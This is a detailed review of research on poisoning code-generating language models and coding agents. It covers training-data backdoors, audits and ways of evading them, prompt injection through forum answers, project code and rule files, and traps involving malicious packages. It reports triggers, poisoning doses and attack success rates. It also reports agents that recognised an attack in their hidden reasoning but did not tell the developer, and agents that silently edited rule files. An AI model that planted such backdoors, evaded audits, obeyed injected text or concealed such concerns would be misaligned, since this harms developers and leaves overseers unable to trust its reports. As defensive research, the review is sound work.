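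*Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in January 2024, tested whether safety training would remove a backdoor. They trained models to insert vulnerabilities when the prompt stated a certain year and to write secure code otherwise. The behaviour survived fine-tuning, reinforcement learning for helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training, which uses prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. According to Zhan and colleagues, one configuration inserted vulnerabilities slightly more often after reinforcement learning, which may have been noise or a result of better coding ability. Hubinger and colleagues deliberately fine-tuned the backdoor into the models, so the study provides little evidence about what an outsider could do with a few documents on the web.

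### The 250-document result

Before October 2025, most researchers described the dose of poison as a share of the training data. Large models train on so much text that an attacker would have to supply an implausible amount to reach even 0.1%. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), by a team from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested whether the share was the right measure. The team pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights). Each standard run used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and the two smaller sizes also had runs with half and double that amount. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random into the training data and trained three models for each combination, 72 in all.

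The poison taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Souly and colleagues measured this by perplexity, which for a text of $T$ tokens is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})\right)$$

Here $p$ is the probability that a language model gives each token based on the tokens before it. Perplexity is low for readable text and very high for random tokens. The team counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger.

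With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's. If the attack had depended on the poisoned share of the training data, the largest model would have needed about 5,400 documents to match the smallest model's share.

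Two smaller sets of tests showed the same pattern. In one, the team resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Poisoned examples made up 0.1% to 5% of the data, but the attack's success depended mainly on how many of them the model had seen. In the other, the team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference, and GPT-3.5 Turbo gave similar results.

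The main test produced gibberish, which a developer would notice at once. A useful attack on a coding agent has to produce code that runs, suits the task and contains a particular defect, which is probably harder to learn. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more documents. They also did not put their pretrained models through realistic post-training, and clean training gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. The result is strong evidence against measuring the dose as a percentage of the training data, at least up to 13 billion parameters, but it does not establish that 250 documents can poison a coding agent.

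### Flawed code from newer open models

In 2026, researchers returned to insecure code, using larger models but also giving the attacker more control. In *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, Yan, Arora and colleagues (2026) repeated CodeBreaker and three older attacks on newer models to test a scanner. They fine-tuned 84 models, each with about 7 billion parameters, on data that was 1% to 5% poison. One of the three flaws they planted was the disabled certificate check from the download example.

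*Poison with Style* (Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest figures for steered code. The attacker in this study fine-tunes an open model, publishes it and waits for developers to adopt it. The main experiment used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct and made a separate poisoned version for each of five common weaknesses. Each poisoning set had about 13,600 to 32,700 examples, roughly half of them flawed. The trigger was the formatting style of the developer's existing code. Tran and colleagues reviewed leading Python projects on GitHub and found that 68% enforce some style, so the trigger could be present without any action by the attacker.

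The table shows the share of the models' completions of real scripts that contained the planted weakness. It also shows the models' scores on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems. The original model scored 85.4 on HumanEval.

| Planted weakness | Relevant scripts, trigger | Relevant scripts, no trigger | Random scripts, trigger | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor input validation | 90.9% | 5.8% | 46.8% | 80.0 |
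| Access to files outside the permitted folder | 64.8% | 5.4% | 29.8% | 80.5 |
| Injected system commands | 80.9% | 3.6% | 30.8% | 79.9 |
| Cross-site scripting (hostile code in a web page) | 95.2% | 9.5% | 83.2% | 82.9 |
| SQL injection | 35.3% | 1.1% | 1.0% | 73.8 |

On the relevant scripts with the trigger present, the original model produced these weaknesses at most 4.2% of the time. The attack clearly worked, but unevenly, and it lowered the model's benchmark scores by 2.5 to 11.6 points on HumanEval and 6.1 to 9.8 on MBPP. A user who compared the poisoned model with the original could notice drops of that size, but someone who saw only the poisoned model might just think it mediocre.

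Tran and colleagues found the flaws by running CodeQL, a popular static analysis tool. This makes the rates easy to reproduce, but a developer who ran CodeQL with the same settings would also get a warning for every flaw the researchers counted. The percentages measure how often the model wrote flawed code, and such code may reach users much less often if the program is carefully checked.

### From poisoned pretraining to a working agent

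*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, October 2026), by a team that included Anthropic researchers, tested what the 250-document study had not. The team trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch. They poisoned only the pretraining data, at 0.1% of 100 billion tokens, then turned each model into a command-line agent with clean fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The trigger was meant to make the agent run a fixed command that fetched and executed the attacker's script. The experiment tested this hijacked action, so it provides no direct evidence about flaws in the code an agent writes.

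One trigger was an ordinary kind of file path that contained a company's name and could occur in a user's own request. Its success rate was 13.1% in the smallest model, 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest. The other trigger, a rare string that the attacker would have to place in something the agent reads, had a success rate of only 10.5% in the largest model. Without a trigger, the command appeared in at most 0.06% of outputs. The poisoned models scored about the same as clean ones on ordinary tests. After pretraining, the largest poisoned model averaged 58.5%, compared with 58.3% for the clean one.

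These success rates count a prompt as a success if the agent issued the command in at least one of 32 attempts. A rate of 92.7% on that measure could result from a success rate of only about 8% per attempt. Hu and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. This is reasonable for a hijacked action, but the figure does not mean that nine in ten runs go wrong.

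The results also make it hard to apply the 250-document figure to agents. A share of 0.1% corresponds to about 500,000 documents here. With the rare trigger, the largest agent issued the command on 1.4% of prompts after training on 2,500 poisoned documents and on 0.8% after training on 50,000. Each result comes from a single training run, so the difference is probably noise. The wording of the poison also mattered greatly. At the same 0.1% share, documents written in another form produced a rate of 3.2% instead of 92.7%.

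Larger models were more vulnerable in this study, but other evidence suggests the opposite. Graf and colleagues poisoned models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters so that they favoured one company over a rival. After clean instruction tuning, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect and one with 709 million parameters kept less than 15%. A mild preference may simply fade more easily than a fixed command. Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable as their own, but say confirming this would take far larger experiments. They also leave open whether poisoned pretraining can durably teach an agent to insert subtle vulnerabilities suited to each project.

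### What later training removes

A company that trains a downloaded model further may weaken a backdoor without removing it. Zhan and colleagues tested this on coding agents built from Qwen models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. They used 2,345 pairs of examples to insert a backdoor that made the agent issue a command that would upload a file of credentials whenever it saw a marker in a code comment. Every version did so in all 100 triggered tests. Clean fine-tuning on software tasks cut the rate to 8%, 20% and 7% respectively. Reinforcement learning then left it almost unchanged, at 7%, 20% and 8%.

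Reinforcement learning probably did so little because a reward for solving the task gives no signal about behaviour that the training tasks don't trigger. Fine-tuning did much more, but an attacker may be able to prepare for it. Another version of the 7-billion-parameter model, which the researchers had trained further to make the backdoor last, still issued the command in 76% of tests after both stages.

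The largest agent, a backdoored 30-billion-parameter model, solved only 6.7% of the tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, while the original model solved 33.7%. A company that tested the backdoored model before using it would probably have rejected it.

Fine-tuning helped much less in *Poison with Style*. Tran and colleagues retrained a smaller poisoned model on 8,000 secure scripts. The rate at which the trigger produced input-validation flaws stayed at 97.8%, and the rate for SQL injection flaws fell from 72.4% to 60.2%. Instructions to write secure code had almost no effect on the main model. One defence cut the attack success rate to about 20%, but mainly because nearly half of the code no longer compiled. The two studies differ in trigger, planted behaviour and amount of clean training, so comparing them doesn't show which of these helps a backdoor survive fine-tuning.

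Some methods aimed specifically at backdoors have worked better. Rubel and colleagues found that most defences did little against poisoned code completion, except fine-pruning, which removes parts of the network and fine-tunes the rest. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites work in which adversarial training on a model's internal activity improved backdoor removal even though the defender didn't know the trigger. Developers have some reason to train against backdoors, but much less to assume that ordinary safety training has removed them.

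### Auditing a suspect model

An audit tries to find a backdoor without knowing its trigger. Yan and colleagues made their 84 poisoned models for CodeScan, a tool that looks directly for insecure code. It gives a model many harmless beginnings of the same kind of function, looks for code structures that keep recurring, and uses another language model to check whether they contain a specified flaw. CodeScan detected all 84 poisoned models, taking about an hour per model on average, and wrongly flagged 7.4% of clean models.

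The person running CodeScan must name the type of flaw in advance, and the tests covered only three types. False alarms would also be a problem if poisoned models were rare. If one in every 1,000 downloadable models were poisoned, a scanner with these rates would flag that one along with about 74 clean ones, so only about 1.3% of the flagged models would be poisoned. A confirmed weakness doesn't prove sabotage either, because code models can develop trigger-like weaknesses during normal training. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) studies these "natural backdoors".

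Other audits try to recover the trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced research towards a practical scanner for open-weight models. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the method detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed hidden output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. For six models trained to write insecure code, whose output varies more, it recovered a working trigger in most cases.

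Phrases that resemble a trigger may help an investigator even if they don't activate it. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), an audit examined an open imitation of a sleeper agent. The top-ranked phrases were close to the trigger, but none of them set off the hidden behaviour. Such clues are less useful when the trigger is an ordinary circumstance. The agent in *SilentCall* (2026) leaks credentials only when its system date falls in 2026, so someone who tested it with an earlier date would have seen nothing wrong.

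*AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as excessive deference or secret political loyalties, and reports that audit success varied greatly with the technique used to train the behaviour into the model. Test models can also be unreliable. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models and excluded six that did not show their documented behaviour clearly enough. Its audit method worked on all seven that remained.

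Attackers can also adapt to an audit once they know how it works. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) presents a method that looks for part of the trigger in a model's weights without running the model. It succeeded on all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. When the researchers planted backdoors in a way meant to defeat the method, it succeeded on none of 16.

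## Experiments on poisoned documents and project text

An adversary needs access to a model's training data or weights to poison the model, but needs much less access to poison what an agent reads. A forum account, an accepted edit to a manual, or a job on the same project may be enough. Researchers have tested many of these routes since 2024. Some counted steered programs and others counted hijacked actions, so a 50% success rate can mean different things in different studies.

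### A plain request for a flaw

The simplest experiment leaves out the document and puts the adversary's text straight into the prompt. Heibel and Lowd (2024) did this in *MaPPing Your Model*, placing the text in the user's message just before the task, and measured flaws in the resulting code. They assumed that an adversary could slip fewer than 500 characters into a prompt, for instance through a retrieved page or an outside tool.

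The text asked for one of three flaws. One fixed the seed of the random number generator, so that supposedly unpredictable values became guessable. Another printed details of the system, and the third created a memory leak that grew each time the function ran. The tasks were the 164 problems of HumanEval, which come with tests, and each model attempted every problem ten times. The main comparison covered seven models, and the full results add two versions of Gemini. Four of the nine are enough to show the pattern:

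| Model | Passed tests, no added text | Passed tests, seed flaw requested | Seed flaw present | Passed tests, memory leak requested | Memory leak present |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 53.5% | 43.8% | 91.5% | 32.1% | 97.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 68.2% | 68.9% | 99.6% | 52.8% | 63.6% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 83.9% | 79.0% | 99.9% | 70.7% | 99.3% |
| GPT-4 Omni | 87.9% | 88.3% | 98.6% | 80.9% | 100.0% |

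These rates also put a floor under the share of programs that passed the tests and carried the flaw. If a share $P$ of programs pass and a share $F$ are flawed, then at least

$$P + F - 1$$

are both. For GPT-4 Omni and the seed flaw, that is at least 86.9% of all programs, while 87.9% passed when nobody had tampered with the prompt. Someone watching the test results would have seen no sign of trouble.

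The models that were better at programming were also better at adding the flaws. GPT-3.5 often wrote only half of the memory leak, and Llama 3 8B broke many of its programs when trying to add flaws. Heibel and Lowd then used 16 security-sensitive tasks covering eight common weaknesses. Every model produced the intended weakness in at least 75% of the tasks, and GPT-4 Omni did so in all 16, although the models had rarely done so unprompted. This second test is weaker evidence because it included only one attempt per task and no check that the programs worked.

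All of this text was in the user's own message, and its instructions were ones developers sometimes give, such as fixing a seed for debugging, so little marked it as untrustworthy. The experiment therefore gives a good estimate of what a 2024 model did once it treated an adversary's instructions as the user's. It doesn't measure how often a model would treat text on a web page or in a project that way.

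### Sound examples, flawed results

An adversary can get a model to write flawed code without asking for it, by planting examples that contain a flaw, as in *CodePoisonRAG*. Two studies from 2025 showed that a model can write flawed code even after reading a correct example.

Zeng, Go and colleagues (2025), in *Inducing Vulnerable Code Generation in LLM Coding Assistants*, studied assistants that look up answers on the web. They took 35 recent questions that the models could not solve unaided from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. To each correct answer they added a short string of characters that means nothing to a person. The attack, which they call HACKODE, counted as a success when the assistant wrote flawed code, such as a program that writes past the end of a buffer. It succeeded in 84.29% of cases on average across four open models with 7 to 15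 billion parameters.

That average comes from conditions that favor the adversary. When the researchers retried the successful poisoned answers with new wordings of the question and prompt, 58% of the attempts succeeded. In a complete assistant application, which fetched the answers from local copies of web pages, 75.92% of the previously successful answers still worked, equivalent to about two thirds of the original 35 questions. Zeng and colleagues also prepared the strings with full access to the models' weights. They did not test closed models, so the result matters most for a company that runs an open model on its own machines.

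In *XOXO*, Štorek, Gupta and colleagues (2025) studied attacks made through a project's own code. The attacker is a colleague of the victim who is allowed to change shared code and knows roughly what the victim will work on and with which assistant. The attacker makes changes that don't affect the code's behaviour, such as renaming a variable. In one demonstration, renaming a single variable in a web application led GitHub Copilot to suggest a database query open to SQL injection, where it had previously suggested a safe one. GitHub fixed the problem after the researchers reported it. An attacker with that much access could write the flaw directly, but this attack leaves the flaw recorded under the victim's name in the project's history.

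The larger experiment also measured flawed code, strictly defined as programs that passed their functional tests but failed their security tests. The attack succeeded in 52% of cases on average, with 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% for GPT-4.1. Those two results each took an average of more than 4,000 queries to the model. An adversary who can try thousands of harmless edits can keep the one that works, but it will only work if the victim's prompt closely resembles the one used in the search.

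*NameTrap* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) drops most of those assumptions. Its adversary publishes a Python file without knowing which model or agent the victim uses. Names in the file are altered to imply that an insecure choice is the project's convention. Six coding agents, all running the mid-sized open model Qwen 3.5 with 27 billion parameters, completed the files, and the intended weakness appeared in 22.5% to 56% of attempts. When Chang and colleagues ran XOXO on the same targets, the rate was 2.1%.

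Chang and colleagues compare these rates with zero because they kept only files whose original versions had produced no such flaw in ten attempts. That baseline is too low, since a file that leads to the flaw 7% of the time still has a 48% chance of producing none in ten attempts ($0.93^{10} \approx 0.48$). Other renamings make a fairer comparison. Averaged over the six agents, the flaw appeared in 31.1% of attempts with the chosen names, 11.8% with random names and 6.6% with neutral ones. The chosen names clearly matter, though the gap may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers kept a poisoned file only if it had already worked once in a trial.

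With the OpenCode agent, the attack success rate ranged from 5% for GPT-5.4-mini to 75% for Gemma 4 31B. The study included small models from OpenAI and Anthropic but none of their largest. Adding a one-sentence reminder to avoid security weaknesses lowered the average rate across 30 combinations of agent and model only from 22.3% to 19.2%, and the rate rose in half of them.

Seven analysis tools found none of the intended weaknesses in the poisoned files, because the files did not contain them. Chang and colleagues detected the weaknesses in the finished programs with Bandit and Semgrep, two static analysis tools that any developer could run.

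### Flaws copied from colleagues

Plain bad code is a more ordinary influence than names or stray characters. Sun and colleagues showed, using frontier models, that agents write more unsafe code when similar code in the project is already unsafe. With no extra instructions, five agents produced secure results 25 to 49 percentage points less often when the surrounding code was unsafe than when it was safe. When the user asked them to follow the project's structure and style, a normal request, the gap widened to between 39 and 55 points.

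Warnings helped, but the gap was still 11 to 32 points when the request told agents to be careful with existing code or reminded them of good security practice. With the security reminder, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote safe code in every trial where its surroundings were safe, but in only 68% of trials where they weren't. In a separate set of web applications, the instruction to be careful also reduced the benefit that agents got from good examples. It seems to have made them rely less on all existing code, without making them better at telling good code from bad.

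The agents seldom warned developers about unsafe code without being asked. Claude Opus 5.5 warned of the possible flaw at the end of 11.8% of the jobs in which it wrote vulnerable code, Claude Opus 5 did so in 5.9%, and the other three models never did. When asked to explain an unsafe choice, the agents said in 76.5% of cases that they had followed similar code elsewhere in the project.

An adversary who gets one piece of unsafe code accepted could therefore lead agents to copy it into parts of the project that other people own and review. Sun and colleagues suggest that those copies could then become examples for further copies. Their experiments cover only one step of this process, so it is unknown how fast the copies would spread or whether ordinary maintenance would remove them faster than agents add them.

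### Rule files

A rule file looks like a better target for an adversary than a source file, because the agent loads it automatically and treats it as guidance. Researchers have used rule files to make agents import bad packages. In the best direct test so far, however, rule files had almost no effect on the security of the code the agent itself wrote.

In *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files*, Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller (2026) wrote rule files that presented removing defensive checks as good engineering, with a mild and a forceful version for each of 12 types of weakness. Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and OpenCode with two open-weight models then completed 36 tasks in real C and C++ projects, with and without the files. The researchers counted a program as secure if it compiled and a known crashing input no longer triggered the flaw.

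The share of secure programs changed by between −8 and +6 percentage points, and four of the six changes were increases. Of 204 pairs of programs written with and without a poisoned file, 30 differed in security. The program written without the file was the secure one in 15 of those pairs and the insecure one in the other 15, which is the split expected by chance.

This result doesn't prove that such files are harmless. Each agent did each task once per condition, and the researchers calculate that they could not distinguish a shift of fewer than six of the 36 tasks, or about 17 percentage points, from chance. The experiment could easily have missed a real effect of ten points.

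Still, the result differs greatly from that of *MaPPing Your Model*, where nearly every program contained the requested flaw. In this study, the models are two years newer, and the text sits in a project file instead of the user's message. The text also states a general principle, whereas Heibel and Lowd dictated particular lines of code. Nobody has varied these differences one at a time. This study and the one by Sun and colleagues both used memory flaws in C and C++ projects. Comparing their results suggests that a working example nearby may influence an agent more than a page of advice does, but the comparison is loose because the tasks differed.

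The agents differed most in what they told the developer. Claude Code mentioned the rule file in about two thirds of its final messages. In one case it explained that it had left out certain checks to comply with the file, and warned that a malformed input could still cause a fault. The two models in OpenCode mentioned the file almost only in their reasoning, which developers may never open.

Agents that suspected the file didn't always write safe code either. In 18 sessions an agent's reasoning described the file as an attack, but only four of those sessions mentioned the file in the final message. On one task DeepSeek V4.1 Flash identified the file as adversarial and decided to ignore it, then wrote insecure code, though it had written secure code without the file. These were single runs, so the difference may have been chance. Still, reasoning such as "this looks like an injection" is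 poor evidence that the code is safe.

### Manuals and research papers

Some documentation now exists mainly for agents to read. Context Hub is a registry that supplies agents with documentation for programming interfaces, and outsiders can contribute to it. *"Stack Overflow for AI Agents" Sounds Great* (2026) tested what would happen if the registry accepted one poisoned document. The agent added a nonexistent package to the project's list of dependencies. An adversary could later publish a package under that name.

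The demonstration comprised 240 isolated runs, covering three models, four settings for how much effort the model makes, and documentation for two interfaces. Claude Haiku, Anthropic's small model, wrote the non-existent package into the project in 100% of runs and never warned the developer. All three models also changed CLAUDE.md, the project's rule file, in some runs. Claude Opus, a much larger model than Haiku, did so in 38% of runs with documentation for the payment company Stripe.

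The change to the rule file is arguably the worse result. A developer who saves the project's state also saves the altered file, so other developers and later sessions load the adversary's guidance even if they never use Context Hub. However, the experiment covered only two interfaces and one registry, so the percentages may depend heavily on the particular documents. If the runs were spread evenly, each combination of interface, model and effort had only ten. The experiment also starts after the adversary's document has been accepted, and getting it accepted is the hardest step.

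Agents also implement methods from research papers, but the experiments on forum answers, project code, rule files and manuals don't directly measure what a poisoned paper would do. The closest evidence comes from Park and colleagues' false technical articles. The articles' success depended mostly on whether the agent could check the claim.

By that standard a research paper is a risky document. Often no other implementation exists to compare against, and running the original experiments may be too expensive. The paper also both specifies what to build and supplies the expected results against which the agent or its user judges the program. An adversary who controls the text can therefore change what counts as correct, as Si and Zhang's adversary did by editing an example. Suppose a paper describes a new way to compress files and its pseudocode omits a check on the length of the input. An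 agent that follows the pseudocode exactly will reproduce both the paper's published figures and its flaw. Results from other kinds of document can't establish how often current agents would notice the omission, so this needs to be tested with research papers.

Papers give an adversary a slow way to influence agents' code, and each one reaches few jobs. An agent reads a project's own files on nearly every job, but it reads a given paper only when somebody wants that method. A published paper also carries a name, and any reader may spot a flaw in its public pseudocode.

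### From instructions to running code

The remaining experiments counted hijacked actions, not flaws in the code that the agent wrote.

In *Your AI, My Shell*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) took rule files from a popular public collection and added instructions to run commands. They wrote 314 such instructions, covering 70 techniques from a standard catalogue of real intrusions, and removed openly hostile wording. They tested Cursor and GitHub Copilot with models such as Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attempt succeeded if the agent ran the harmful command the adversary wanted, such as a search for stored passwords. Between 41% and 84% of attempts succeeded, depending on the set-up.

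All of those attempts ran with automatic approval switched on, so the agent could run commands without asking. Many developers work that way. For developers who read each command first, the figures are closer to an upper limit, although Liu and colleagues point out that some attacks can succeed without automatic approval.

Newer models seem to obey plain planted commands less often, judging by the low rates Ye and colleagues found for commands hidden in web pages. But an adversary who controls a project can instead plant code that runs when the agent does something routine. The agent then has no instruction to refuse, so it has to notice the code before running it.

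Zhu and colleagues measured this in *Beyond the Payload*, and their outcome was a hijacked action: a planted secret left the machine. They held the adversary's side fixed and varied what the user did. The main experiment used Codex with GPT-5.4 and covered every combination of four tasks, four ways of wording the request, three sets of skills and rules, 20 real projects and two ways of planting the code:

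$$4 \times 4 \times 3 \times 20 \times 2 = 1{,}920 \text{ runs}$$

The choice of task made the largest difference. The secret escaped in 45.5% of runs when the task was to run the tests, 24.9% when it was to install and build the project, 14.8% when it was to add a feature, and 8.6% when it was to fix a bug. This is partly because an agent asked to run tests will run the test files. But the agents also judged similar material differently depending on the task. Among runs in which the agent had read the poisoned file, the secret escaped in 51.3% of test-running jobs and the agent raised an alarm in 11.3%. For installation jobs, the figures were 26.4% and 35.7%. Agents setting up a project apparently inspected its configuration with some suspicion, while those running tests simply used the test files.

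The user's wording had less effect. Zhu and colleagues collected real requests from social media, grouped them by style and rewrote each task in three of the styles. The secret leaked in 24.2% of runs with the standard wording, compared with 20.6% for chatty, vague requests, 19.4% for very terse ones and 26.2% for requests full of typos. Only the drop for terse requests was statistically significant ($p = 0.036$), and it would not remain so after correcting for the three comparisons.

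Even if the drop is real, it is no reason to write terse requests. Zhu and colleagues give two incompatible explanations for it. One is that the agent explores more and so discovers the poison, and the other is that it explores less and so never reaches it. Their worked example supports the second explanation. Given the terse request, the agent made 37 tool calls instead of 52 and ran two test commands instead of six, and it never reached the planted code because it checked its work less thoroughly.

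Adding security rules to the agent's instructions led to more alarms but did not clearly reduce successful attacks, often because the alarm came after the code had run. The pattern across tasks was similar for other combinations of agent and model. Codex was the most vulnerable, with both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 was the most resistant.

A person who downloaded the same project and ran its tests would also have triggered the planted code. The experiment therefore measures how well an agent inspects unfamiliar code before using it. Zhu and colleagues did not give human developers the same jobs, so these rates do not show whether agents do this worse than people. Agents may still be at greater risk because they can install and test dozens of strangers' projects in a day with nobody watching.

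*Trojan Horse* (Yang, Hou and colleagues, October 2026) suggests that better models have not closed this gap. The study tested poisoned projects on four harnesses and also measured hijacked actions, so an attack succeeded only if the planted code took effect while the agent did a legitimate job. The success rate averaged above 60%, ranging from 65% for Claude Code to 75% for DeepSeek's harness. Installing a lasting backdoor succeeded more than 90% of the time on every harness, while stealing data or destroying files was harder.

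Yang and colleagues tailored each poisoned project to the agent under attack, which partly explains why their figures differ from those of Zhu and colleagues. When they tested Claude Code with data-stealing projects tailored to other agents, the success rate fell to 32.3%. Projects tailored to Claude Code worked on the other three harnesses 78.6% of the time. An attacker who doesn't know which agent a victim uses would therefore do best to tailor projects to the most resistant one.

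## Experiments on poisoned libraries, packages and skills

An adversary who cannot get text into a project may still reach it through the outside software it installs. Python projects mostly install packages from the public registry PyPI, and JavaScript projects from npm. Neither registry reviews a package when it is first uploaded.

### How a dependency does harm

Suppose the agent writing the download function decides it needs a package. The package's name may come from the project's list of dependencies, a README or the model's memory of similar code. The agent then runs an install command, and a package manager, such as Python's pip, looks up the name in a registry, picks a version and downloads it. A Python package can run its own code during installation, with the developer's permissions, and again whenever a program imports it. Pip does not check whether the name is the one the developer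 meant, the source is trustworthy or the version has known flaws.

A dependency can do harm through its code or its documentation. Malicious code may steal secrets during installation, or stay in the finished program and harm its users. Even if the code is sound, the manual or examples may mislead the agent, as other poisoned documents do, and a malware scan of the code would not detect this.

### Names, sources and versions

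*Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, by Bagmar and Saraf, is the fullest test of how agents install packages. The researchers built small Python projects with traps in their setup instructions, configuration or error messages. Without mentioning security, they asked agents to install everything and confirm that the main module would import. The twelve scenarios fell into five classes, and one of them, the untrusted registry, had two versions. In June 2026, the researchers tested nine combinations of four harnesses and seven models, counting Cursor's automatic model selection as a model. They ran each combination on each trap 10 or 30 times. They counted a trap as caught only if the agent avoided or flagged the problem before installing anything.

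The table pools the results and gives the range across the nine combinations.

| Class | Trap | Caught overall | Worst combination | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Obvious misspelling | 99% | 97% | 100% |
| Name | Plausible variant, usually a hyphen or dot out of place | 80% | 7% | 100% |
| Name | Misspelling in the dependency list | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Name | Misspelling with a reassuring explanation | 87% | 43% | 100% |
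| Name | README and dependency list disagree | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Name | 377 misspellings in one list | 49% | 0% | 100% |
| Source | Extra registry with a plausible reason to use it | 61% | 0% | 100% |
| Source | Untrusted registry on the same machine | 19% | 0% | 100% |
| Source | Untrusted registry on the web | 33% | 0% | 100% |
| Source | Extra registry named only inside the dependency list | 28% | 0% | 100% |
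| Version | Version with a published vulnerability | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Configuration | Build file that redirects the package manager | 33% | 0% | 100% |
| Output | Error message that recommends a package | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Agents were much better at noticing a wrong name than a wrong source. The main exception was plausible variants of a name, which Cursor installed in 28 of 30 runs. More capable models were not consistently better at catching these variants. In Claude Code, the small Haiku 4.5 caught 23 of 30, while the larger Sonnet 4.6 caught 19.

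Bagmar and Saraf suspect that training data explains the gap. Security advisories often discuss misspelt packages, whereas an extra registry is a routine setting in companies that keep private packages. If so, agents have roughly the opposite weakness to people, who often fall for misspellings. Bagmar and Saraf didn't test this explanation or give human developers the same tasks.

One combination, Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, caught every trap in every run except the vulnerable versions. Before refusing the registry on the same machine, Opus downloaded the package without installing it, opened it and found code that collected secrets. In a run where Sonnet failed, it followed the README and reported that setup was complete. A mid-2026 model could therefore judge the sources, but most combinations didn't inspect them.

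The models could also describe the vulnerabilities in the vulnerable versions when asked, but no agent refused to install one in 270 runs. Opus named the flaw after installing the package in 28 of 30 runs in Claude Code and 15 of 30 in Copilot's command-line tool. A late warning still helps with an outdated package, because the developer can upgrade it before anyone exploits the flaw, but it helps much less with a malicious package, whose code may already have run. Across the first four name traps, agents installed a package with the wrong name in 91 runs, and in 68 of those they noticed only afterwards.

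Instructions helped only with the specific danger they mentioned. After a detailed warning about package sources, the three models in Codex caught the hidden registry 93% of the time, up from 0%, but they still caught none of the vulnerable versions. In a separate test, telling Sonnet to check versions raised its catches from 2 of 10 to 10 of 10. The researchers also wrote a small program that checks names, sources and versions before an installation starts. It caught 10 of the 11 traps they tried, but they had designed it with those traps in mind.

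The weakness with untrusted sources also appears outside Python. The researchers tested three models with two untrusted npm registries and one untrusted registry for Cargo, Rust's package manager. Only Opus refused before the package's code ran, and it did so only with the external npm registry.

### One model in two harnesses

Even with the same model and project, how often the model caught the untrusted registry depended on the harness, though neither harness was safer overall. When the registry was on the local machine, Opus caught it in 10 of 10 runs in Claude Code but only 9 of 30 in Copilot's tool. When the registry was on the web, Sonnet caught it in none of 10 runs in Claude Code and all 10 in Copilot's tool.

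Bagmar and Saraf credit Claude Code's pause for approval before a command runs, and Copilot's security-minded instructions to the model. The swap is good evidence that the harness matters, but the two products differ in too many ways to tell which part is responsible. The pause is also a less certain explanation because no one was there to approve anything during the runs. Still, a model's safety record in one product may not carry over to another.

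The table's percentages for the source traps might be different for another project, because each trap was a single project that the researchers ran repeatedly. In the first four name traps, the researchers counted an attempt to install a package with a bad name as a failure, even though nobody had registered those names. A real attacker would have had to register the name first.

### Packages that do not exist

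A model can also produce a wrong package name without getting it from a file, which researchers call package hallucination. In the Cambridge lecture *Reliable Software and Security Engineering with Unreliable Tools*, Khachaturov (2026) explains that the model completes a plausible import statement without checking whether the package exists. Package names follow loose conventions, so a model that has seen thousands of them can easily make up a new one that looks right.

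The largest study is *We Have a Package for You!* by Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), which appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. They gave 16 models programming questions and collected 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript. They identified the packages the code needed by looking for install commands and asking each model to list the packages, then compared the names with the registries' lists. Of 2.23 million package names, 19.7% did not exist. The rate was 5.2% for OpenAI's commercial models and 21.7% for open models. In total, the models invented 205,474 different names.

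Most of the invented package names were not misspellings of real ones. Only 13.4% of the distinct invented Python names were within two characters of a real package, and nearly half were at least six characters away. Another 8.7% were real JavaScript packages that the model had offered for Python, and 0.17% were names of deleted packages. The exact cause is unknown, though three of the four models that Spracklen and colleagues examined correctly classified names as real or invented by the model itself more than 75% of the time. As with the vulnerable versions, a model may contain useful information that it doesn't apply while writing code.

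Newer commercial models have improved little on the best model of 2024. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put the same questions to five models released between mid-2025 and early 2026. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package names they gave did not exist. The lowest rate in the older study was also 3.6%, for GPT-4 Turbo. DeepSeek V3.2, the only one of the five with open weights, did about as well as the others. Small open models still do much worse. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), the average rate was 47.9% for smaller Qwen models and 27.6% for larger ones, with similar drops in the DeepSeek and Gemma families.

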